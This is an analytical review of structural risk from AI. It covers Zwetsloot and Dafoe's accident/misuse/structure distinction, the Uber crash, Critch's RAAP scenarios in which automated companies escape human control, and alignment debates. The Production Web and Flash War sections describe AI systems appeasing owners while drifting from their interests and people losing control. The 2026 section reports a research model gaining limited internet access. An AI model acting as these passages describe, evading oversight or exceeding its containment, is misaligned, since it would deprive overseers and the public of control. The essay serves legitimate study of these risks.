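# Structural risk from AI: the accounts of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Critch, and Critch and Russell

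## Accident, misuse and structure: Zwetsloot and Dafoe's distinction

Structural risk from AI is the risk of harm caused by the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI systems. Three works have shaped the idea. In 2019 the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote a 2021 post on how a world of many powerful AI-enabled actors could go wrong. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote TASRA, a taxonomy of harms to whole societies. All four argue that AI can do great damage without a malicious user or a single faulty system.

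### The last step in the chain

When the essay appeared, people who worried about AI mostly divided the dangers into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as faking a video to disrupt an election or building a drone to carry a bomb to its target. Engineers try to prevent accidents by making systems easier to interpret and harder to break, while people who fear misuse want to keep powerful tools away from those who would abuse them.

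Zwetsloot and Dafoe find the categories of accident and misuse useful but object to relying on them alone. They argue that the two categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is usually much longer and offers more places to intervene.

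Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how much the risk would have fallen if one agent had behaved differently, for example if a malicious user had lost interest or an engineer had taken more care. The misuse or accident view is adequate if the risk would have dropped sharply. If it would have stayed about the same, the analysis should focus on what social scientists call "structure", the environment and incentives within which people act, as opposed to "agency", what individuals choose to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche. A particular event sets the snow moving, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

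Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking train schedules forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that feared attack could not wait to learn its neighbour's intentions, and its own precautions looked like preparations to attack. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways contributed to the war, so the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't prove that it operated.

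### AI's effect on structure: nuclear forces

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, AI can change the structure in which people make decisions, and the existing structure can also change how people build and deploy AI.

The best-developed example of the first direction is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each state keeping a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after an enemy has attacked first. Those weapons survive because they are hard to find or hard to destroy. If AI, along with better sensors, lets one state collect and process enough data to track another's missiles, submarines and command posts, the second state can no longer count on its weapons surviving. In a crisis it has a reason to escalate early, before it loses them, even if its leaders want only to defend themselves. The first state can work this out too, so it also has a reason not to wait. AI would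 then have raised the chance of war, even if neither side used autonomous weapons.

The risk is structural in the sense that replacing one leader with a calmer one helps somewhat but leaves the submarines exposed. Kilian (2024) points out in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* that the balance could collapse if a state merely suspects that its rival can find its submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the scenario's plausibility remains to be seen. They sketch similar mechanisms more briefly elsewhere. If AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders, states will feel pressure to break into each other's networks first. If it gives larger firms an advantage, markets will drift towards monopoly.

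### Structure's effect on AI: the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the crash as an example because it looks like a textbook accident. Commentators first blamed the car's "brittle" vision. According to the essay, investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

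The essay came out in February 2019. That November, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which complicates the essay's account in several places.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision. The commentators who blamed the car's perception were therefore partly right, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe dismiss them too quickly.

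"The emergency brake" also refers to two separate things. The Volvo had factory-fitted automatic braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's system delayed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. After that second, it would not brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory braking switched on, and the car missed her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

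The NTSB gives technical reasons for both braking decisions, and none of them involves rivals or the chief executive. This does not refute the essay, because "too many false alarms" and "it will look bad" may well describe the same worry, and engineers have little reason to tell investigators that they feared for their jobs. Still, the competitive motive is the least well supported link in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account.

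The parts of the story they left out support their view better. In the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. The operator in Tempe had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had no safety division and rarely looked at the footage from the cameras trained on its operators. Arizona did not review the safety of such tests before they began, and the federal government did not require safety self-assessments. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, made a complaint very close to theirs when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal reported in *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

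Even so, the board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Marc Green objects to that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that so many routine laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable. Criminal liability also fell on the operator. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

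The result of the one-agent test here depends on who counts as the agent. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so a different person in the seat might have saved Herzberg's life. But replacing individual operators might not have made the whole programme much safer. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked, and any replacements would have faced the same tedium alone.

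If we treat Uber itself as the agent, though, the risk falls quickly. After the crash, the company put a second person back in the car, moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and dropped the one-second delay. It didn't need an agreement with its competitors to do any of this. The crash is good evidence that incentives inside a firm can produce an "accident", but much weaker evidence that the market left the firm no choice. Competition doesn't always reduce safety, since many buyers will pay for a safer car. The pressure to reduce it is worst where the danger falls on outsiders such as Herzberg, who was neither Uber's customer nor its employee.

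Two recent papers apply a similar reading to AI developers generally. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares them with the organisations behind three technological disasters and argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) looks for hazards in the design of the whole system and argues that it is better to remove a hazard than to guard against it afterwards. Both papers rely largely on past disasters in other fields, which make the pattern plausible for AI companies but don't show how common it is among them.

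### Perspective or category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure a "perspective", to use alongside those of accident and misuse. Readers soon began treating it as a third category of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for instance, lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites the essay for structural risks.

Sam Clarke's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, tries to undo this. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that any risk can have structural causes, including one that everybody would classify as accident or misuse. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the total risk from AI is structural, though one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, or how much a change in people's incentives would reduce it. They allow that someone could define a category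 of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as that person says so and accepts that the category's boundaries will be vague. In a footnote they add that the avalanche idea is essentially what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to lead to the same outcome whichever agents carry out which steps.

A few months later David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommended that post as a good primer but also classed the large majority of existential risk from AI as "structural", like climate change. Clarke and Whittlestone had advised against this kind of claim, but Krueger's main point holds despite the slip. Krueger argues that calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it and excuses the developers, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted the result. Krueger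 expects something in between, caused by people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. A later note clarifies that Krueger objects to using the two words as a dichotomy, more than to either word alone.

Several readers understood "accident" differently. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no one in particular was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, added that Three Mile Island was also called an "accident", and the official commission still assigned plenty of blame. The technical literature tends to support their reading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" and does not mention foresight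 in the definition. Krueger thought the distinction between accident and misuse was useful in that paper, which aimed to show that misuse is not the only danger, but that it was a poor guide to the nature of the risk.

A commenter under Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing a finer scale from the law. It runs down from intent to oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (the person knows there is a chance of harm) and negligence (they ought to have known). "Accident" is left for harm that nobody could have expected them to foresee. This answers Krueger's complaint rather well. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and sent out a car that was not designed to allow for them, which on this scale looks like negligence at least. But the scale grades the state of mind of one person or company, so it cannot answer Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question of why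 many companies in the same position would make the same choice.

Kilian has made the most sustained attempt at a classification, in a paper first released in 2024 and revised in 2025. It has three classes:

- *Antecedent structural causes*, where existing pressures make an AI system more dangerous. A company in a race releases a misaligned model before it has finished testing.
- *Antecedent AI system causes*, where the technology changes society, as when social media algorithms shift what people believe.
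- *Deleterious feedback loops*, where each feeds the other. Kilian's example is the rivalry between the United States and China: distrust led Washington to restrict exports of advanced chips, and the restrictions sped up China's own chip-making.

The first two classes are the essay's two directions under new names. The loops add something new because they explain how pressure can build up with no further push from outside. However, the scheme doesn't separate risks cleanly. Kilian places the use of AI to design a bioweapon in the second class, though it is also misuse, and admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. Kilian also concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a category.

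Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind and co-authored its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which names structural risks as one of four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other three are misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent) and mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines AGI as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

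Shah and colleagues use the one-agent test from 2019 as a definition, which narrows the structural area. Better safety controls on one car would have saved Herzberg, so under this definition her death counts as a mistake, and the staffing and oversight decisions behind it fall outside the structural area. Shah and colleagues do warn that their list is "not a categorization" and that real cases will mix the areas. They then put structural risks outside the scope of the paper, because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply by itself. That is reasonable for a paper on technical methods, and they add that some of their technical work may still help, since a regulator can only hold models to a standard if somebody knows how to train models to meet it.

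### Norms, institutions and the calls to slow down

To address structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, biosecurity experts and ethicists already working on AI policy, because social scientists and historians study how wars, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone wanting them. They also wanted governments and companies to start work on collective norms and institutions, since no party acting alone can relieve a pressure that affects everyone.

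Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. No overarching authority exists between countries. The essay cites Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would take the path to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Every state can sincerely take the same position. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that for a norm to hold in such conditions, the parties must see the problem in much the same way, agree which lines nobody may cross, and have both the technology to check compliance and enough political power to make the threat of punishment believable. Even then, success is not certain. Their precedents are the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic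 Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

The 2026 calls to slow AI development are the closest anyone has come to trying this advice. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), but still opposed a general pause.

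A firm can pause its own work, as OpenAI did when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the new containment rules. These measures dealt with a hazard inside OpenAI but did not slow other firms, and a firm that stopped for a year would probably just lose its place to a competitor. The pace of the whole field is therefore more clearly structural than the Uber case under the one-agent test.

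Amodei's plan covers some of the four conditions better than others. Outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories would provide monitoring, and a government power to block risky training would provide enforcement. The lines are less clear. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a "much stronger" model helps to build the next one, and someone would have to decide how much stronger. An American law also would not bind laboratories in China, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.

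The plan's critics distrust the people behind it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules to its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is hard to dismiss when the leading companies are asking to set the pace, since a rule that slows everybody can also protect whoever is ahead. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions don't protect against this, because a cartel also needs a common aim, agreed limits, and ways to watch its members and punish those who cheat.

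## Processes that continue whichever agents take part: Critch's account

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test can identify a risk as structural but can't explain why the risk would persist. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tries to explain this through robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs. A "multipolar" world has several powerful AI-enabled actors, rather than one as in a "unipolar" world. Critch tells several stories in which a multipolar world ends in human extinction and no single person or machine is the cause.

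### Robustness, agent-agnosticism and control loops

Critch's example of a RAAP is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the distracted walker takes steps to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it matters little who walks at the front and chooses the route, and who follows at the back.

Critch suspects that some paths to disaster with AI would continue even if one system or company were aligned or shut down. Aligning or shutting down that one might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies work under, just as keeping one of the walkers away from the restaurant can be harder than talking the whole group out of going.

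A process that recovers from disturbances probably contains a control loop, meaning feedback that brings it back on course. On the walk, the loop is the straggler's wish to rejoin the group. In a market, it is competitive pressure, because a firm with slow methods loses business until it adopts faster ones or closes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells Critch's main story, describes a more specific loop, in which shareholders revolt when a company's quarterly returns lag behind those of fully automated competitors. Critch also gives the engineering example of a tightly coupled system, where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Engineers often patch problems in such a system by adding more tight couplings, so it becomes steadily more coupled whoever maintains it.

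Critch claims that mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs. Economists call the set of rules under which agents interact a mechanism. In sociology, a field is a social arena in which people's surroundings explain their behaviour better than free choice or chance does. The post does not work through an example, but suppose that shareholders can dismiss any board that earns less than its rivals (the mechanism). Executives across the industry then automate because the others are automating (the field), and the industry keeps automating no matter who runs the firms (the RAAP). If Critch is right, interventions should target the rules.

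Critch describes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective as fairly agent-agnostic, but thinks they pay too little attention to the control loops that keep a harmful pattern going. The criticism is fair, because their avalanche comparison has no such loop. Many different skiers could set off an avalanche on the same slope, but if someone levelled the slope, nothing in the comparison would make it steep again. A control loop would restore the danger unless someone broke the loop. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore goes a little too far in treating the avalanche and the RAAP as essentially the same idea.

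### The Production Web

Critch's central story, the Production Web, resembles an earlier one by the blogger Scott Alexander, whose "ascended economy" is a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving human values. In Critch's story, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and technology companies use it to build management assistants. These assistants study a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it, some even replace their chief executives with it, and firms that hold back start to fall behind.

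The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly deal with one another. *TASRA* (2023) calls this tendency "closing the loop". Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything trade with companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, until the group needs no outside input. One company in the group then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human staff at most of these companies, and the staff have received very generous retirement packages.

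People benefit from this for a while, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned early on to produce good business results. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies switch from human-run banks, which are too slow, to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. The courts are little help, because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard, under which companies are judged by whether they leave consumers worse off, and prices are low.

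By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

This is version 1a. Critch then changes who does what:

| | 1a | 1b | 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First jobs automated** | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
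| **Banks** | Companies leave them for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate themselves and keep the business |
| **Governments** | Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing | As in 1a | Regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies |
| **Outcome** | People lose control, then the resources they need | The same | The same |

The same competitive pressure to produce operates in all three versions, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether the old banks automate or lose their customers to competitors that have. Version 1c is the most useful of the three because people in it try to resist. Countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones either loosen theirs or decline in importance, so a second control loop operates between states. Some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web,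 but the governments find that this would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch wrote all three versions to end in the same way, so they don't count as three pieces of evidence. Critch more or less acknowledges this, remarking that readers who can easily imagine the stories probably can because they already find the market forces realistic. The stories illustrate what a RAAP would look like without showing that this one exists.

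In a fourth, much faster version, self-running software organisations that trade in a new digital currency make deals with almost every major company within about 150 days. Early in the second year, three of these organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and people die out, as in the earlier versions.

### Flash War

In Critch's other fast story, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In the first version, the systems automatically retaliate with full force if they detect an attack. In the second, human officers watch the systems' output, under public instructions to retaliate in the same way. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

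Critch accepts that one could call this war an accident, and that less error-prone detectors would make it less likely. But the malfunction is catastrophic only because each country has answered a major threat with a major threat of its own, and that arrangement is a RAAP. Critch concludes that "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" "are not mutually exclusive event labels". The post doesn't identify the control loop in this example, but presumably a country that withdrew its threat would feel exposed and soon restore it.

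The version with human officers assumes that they obey. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Who was on duty that night mattered a great deal, but the nuclear standoff continued afterwards. So deterrence can be agent-agnostic even if the response to a particular alarm depends on who is on duty.

### Lowering the pressure

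Critch describes two ways to explain an extinction like the one in the Production Web scenario. In the agent-focused account, many agents destroyed humanity together, and each played a significant part but none was primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against marginalising or killing people. In the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure to increase production gradually caused people to lose control of the world and then to die out, so the remedy is to reduce that pressure.

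Critch compares the two accounts to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, but critics of the post argue that the agent-focused remedy would be enough.

The agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a "more tolerable level" and to introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch does not define either goal. Further work would have to settle what level is tolerable in a given industry, and what evidence would convince the people in it that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one. Critch also does not propose a way to measure the pressure or name anyone with the authority to lower it.

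Critch acknowledges this, saying that the post is about problems because bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. That is a reasonable defence, but the post gives a legislator little to act on. Two people could accept all of it and still disagree about whether competition between AI developers is already too intense.

Critch complains that there is almost no overlap between the people who think technically about existential risk from AI and those who think technically about agent-agnostic processes. Critch wants more safety researchers to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment and researchers can watch alliances or tragedies of the commons develop among them. Critch also praises *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Dafoe wrote with researchers from DeepMind.

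Some RAAPs protect people. Critch's examples include the routines of high-reliability organisations, which manage dangerous operations with very few disasters, and Clark and Hadfield's (2020) proposal for competitive markets in regulation. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, they suggest that governments should set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business. This differs from self-regulation because the government decides what counts as success.

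Clark and Hadfield want to attract private money and talent to a job governments struggle to keep up with. They point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that private regulators would probably develop new regulatory technologies, some of them using AI.

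This presumably appeals to Critch because if one regulator failed or fell behind, another could take its customers, and oversight would continue. But the scheme could go wrong much as version 1c does. A company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one, just as the automated companies do business in lenient countries. Clark and Hadfield recognise the risk of capture and collusion. They treat the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings, and find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in Britain's approved regulators for legal services. Their safeguard is a government that regulates the regulators. This would require officials who can tell whether a company has achieved the required outcome, which officials in the Production Web can no longer do.

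### How to tell whether something is a RAAP

Critch does not say what would show that a process is not a RAAP, but the definition suggests two tests. If interfering with one participant stops the process or permanently changes its course, the process isn't robust. If swapping the participants' roles changes the outcome, it isn't agent-agnostic. The walkers would fail this second test if only one of them knew where the restaurant was. A firm that refused to automate and kept its customers for many years would count against calling competitive automation a RAAP, as would a country that kept strict rules and lost no business.

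In practice a defender could explain away such cases, because Critch says only that the steps are "somewhat" agnostic about who carries them out, and that banking and management become automated "eventually". A firm that has resisted automation for ten years may still automate later. Almost any trend also looks robust if one describes its result broadly enough.

A more exact definition appears in an aside for readers who want to treat a RAAP as an agent in its own right, which Critch advises against. On this definition, an agent *R* is a RAAP running on "host" agents *A*₁ to *A*ₙ if it meets two conditions:

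- The boundary between *R* and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the hosts.
- *R* tends to keep functioning if someone interferes with it at the level of one host.

The second condition covers only interference with one agent at a time. A race between companies might continue if any one of them left but end if the three largest agreed to stop. Where a few firms lead an industry, a process could therefore meet the definition and still be fairly easy to end by agreement.

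In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Jonathan Uesato asked for a study of a single RAAP, covering its causes, the empirical evidence for its existence and how it contributes to different threats. This was a good request, because the post has definitions, stories and citations but no data. Critch gives the "race to the bottom" on safety among AI companies as an example of a RAAP, but notes that Hunt, in a 2020 policy paper, also found precedents for races to the top and to the middle, with differences between industries. Competition may be a control loop in all these cases, but researchers would need to check which way it pushes in each industry.

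Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, described a setting as agent-agnostic if roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. On this definition, one would check whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what any one firm did. Gilbert's definition is easier to investigate than Critch's, because a researcher can check whether firms in the same market position behave alike under different leaders. It is also weaker, because roles might explain a pattern very well even if no feedback restores the pattern after a disturbance.

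One reviewer of Critch's post, who admired it and had assigned it to everyone they mentored on alignment, objected that nearly all its scenarios assume that a large part of the economy can and does make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers may turn against firms that automate. The reviewer expected that more detailed scenarios could account for most of these factors.

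That argument seems right that automation would spread, since efficient firms only have to grow faster than the others. It is less convincing about the ending, which requires automation to go so far that people lose control of land and water. If hospitals, farms and public services resisted automation for decades, governments would have much longer to respond.

The objection also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to reduce competitive pressure. A monopolist can afford to keep its human managers, unlike a small supplier with thin margins. Gilbert thinks multipolar failure is most likely to come from particular market failures, which might call for antitrust action against AI firms on new grounds. Breaking up a dominant firm on the usual grounds would increase the competition that Critch wants to reduce.

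## Whether aligning each system would prevent the harm

Other AI safety researchers objected, in comments on the 2021 post, that the automated companies in Critch's stories do harm because the AI systems running them are misaligned in the ordinary way. If they are right, the remedy is single-single alignment, making one AI system do what its one user or owner wants. (Some of the commenters call this one-to-one or intent alignment.) Reducing competitive pressure would then matter much less than Critch thinks.

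### Why the shareholders lose out

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that the management assistants and self-running organisations in Critch's stories do not serve the goals of their own users and owners. Kosoy agreed that a world with many AI systems raises extra technical problems. For example, systems loyal to different users might ruin a shared resource, and safe systems might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But Kosoy did not find these problems in the stories.

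Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, applied this argument to shareholders. A company with aligned AI can automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any of them, so competition need not drive it out of business. Competition does not determine what the company does with the proceeds, which it would pass to its shareholders or spend on what they want. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as the companies in the story do to secure electricity and factories. The shareholders in the story lose everything and die, so at some point their companies must have stopped working for them.

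Another commenter pointed out in response that a company that maximises its share price doesn't necessarily benefit its shareholders. It might poison the town where one of them lives, or ruin a competitor in which the same person holds shares. An AI system could therefore raise the share price exactly as instructed and leave the owners worse off. Christiano's argument still holds if "aligned" means serving the owners' interests as a whole, but such a system is much harder to build than one that raises a share price.

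Christiano had also asked why any company would want to maximise production, which is how Critch's post loosely describes the companies' objective. When Critch and Russell retold the story in *TASRA*, they had the companies pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This origin is believable, because a developer could easily train a system on executives' past decisions. But it doesn't answer the objection that the systems are misaligned. Human executives also want to stay alive, and software that copied their pursuit of market share without that wish has learned its owners' goals badly. *TASRA* still describes the companies' objectives as misaligned with human survival, which is what Kosoy and Christiano had said about the first version.

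### Check-ins and the missing bargain

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. 1 raised to any power is 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. That is the chance that a system would get a million decisions right in a row if it had a 99.99% chance of getting each one right and its errors were independent. On average, though, the system would make about 100 mistakes in that million, and a company can survive 100 mistakes if it notices and corrects them. The calculation is therefore a good argument against expecting perfection, but the errors would lead to disaster only if they were hard to reverse or built on one another.

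Critch's account of how the harm might build up is more persuasive. In the story, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, and they answer, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Every board wishes the others would stop giving their AI systems this freedom, but neither the boards nor the systems manage to agree to stop, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

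This is a bargaining failure, meaning that all parties would have given something up to avoid the outcome but failed to agree to avoid it. Critch admitted that the original post should have used the term. On this account, the chief executive obeys its board throughout, and the harm occurs because the boards fail to reach a bargain with one another.

Christiano was not convinced. He sees a system that keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next, while drifting further from what the owner really wants, as a central case of misalignment. He would expect this behavior if researchers made no progress and companies deployed the systems of 2021 in this role. In his view, an aligned chief executive wouldn't need constant supervision to keep it from doing things it knew would kill the board.

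A third participant suggested that the two were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and the pressure to skip the check is the main problem. But if each check took a large part of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The participants did not settle which is more likely, and the answer may change as systems become more capable and their decisions harder to follow.

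Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on alignment, thought that the story requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would stop being plausible if either went much better. Critch agreed. Critch and Christiano still disagreed about what additional researchers should work on. Critch expected technology companies to work hard to make their systems obedient, because they profit from it, and wanted more people to work on bargaining. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that customers might be content with systems that merely appear to do a good job. Critch's story supports Christiano on the second point, since the boards in it knowingly accept less alignment in return for speed.

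### How quickly a careful owner falls behind

Critch's argument also depends on how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano considered a case in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human purposes. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half.

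If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is smaller. While the average owner's wealth grows 10,000-fold, the other's grows by

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,890.

The ratio of the two is about 0.69, so the careful owner loses about 31% of the original share but ends up thousands of times richer in absolute terms. The owner would lose half of that share only after roughly 28-million-fold growth. This strengthens Christiano's point that selection against human values would work very slowly.

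The result depends heavily on the size of the sacrifice. An owner who reinvested only 50% would end the same period with about 1% of the original share. Christiano thought keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a very small fraction of a fast-growing economy, unless alignment is expensive. The calculation also assumes everybody's property is secure. Christiano expected war and expropriation to redistribute wealth much faster than differences in saving would, and thought it would be more useful to discuss treaties that might prevent war and expropriation.

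Critch accepted that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but worried about the early years of a race. In Critch's example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A group inside the first comes to care more about efficient business, but this happens too gradually for the two cultures' leaders to meet and stop it. The group makes its culture more productive, and the second culture, feeling threatened, lets a similar group grow. Critch thought such groups would cooperate well because their aims are simple and alike.

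Christiano asked for a concrete case, and asked why the production-minded groups in two countries would help each other more than the countries do, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. But aligned companies could make the same deal, so it gives the power-seeking group no special advantage, and the thread contains no better example of Critch's mechanism.

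### Honest advisers and powerful governments

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, extended the argument to governments. If AI systems are aligned well enough not to lie to their users about a coming catastrophe, these very capable advisers will warn the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else are about to die. Those governments already regulate companies, and invade small countries, for much less serious reasons. They are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to afford to slow down. Shulman thought their position was much more like avoiding nuclear war, where leaders fear for their own lives, than like climate policy, where they make sacrifices mainly for others.

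Shulman concluded that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk, with two qualifications. The United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advice, though Shulman thought they probably wouldn't. The balance could also change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

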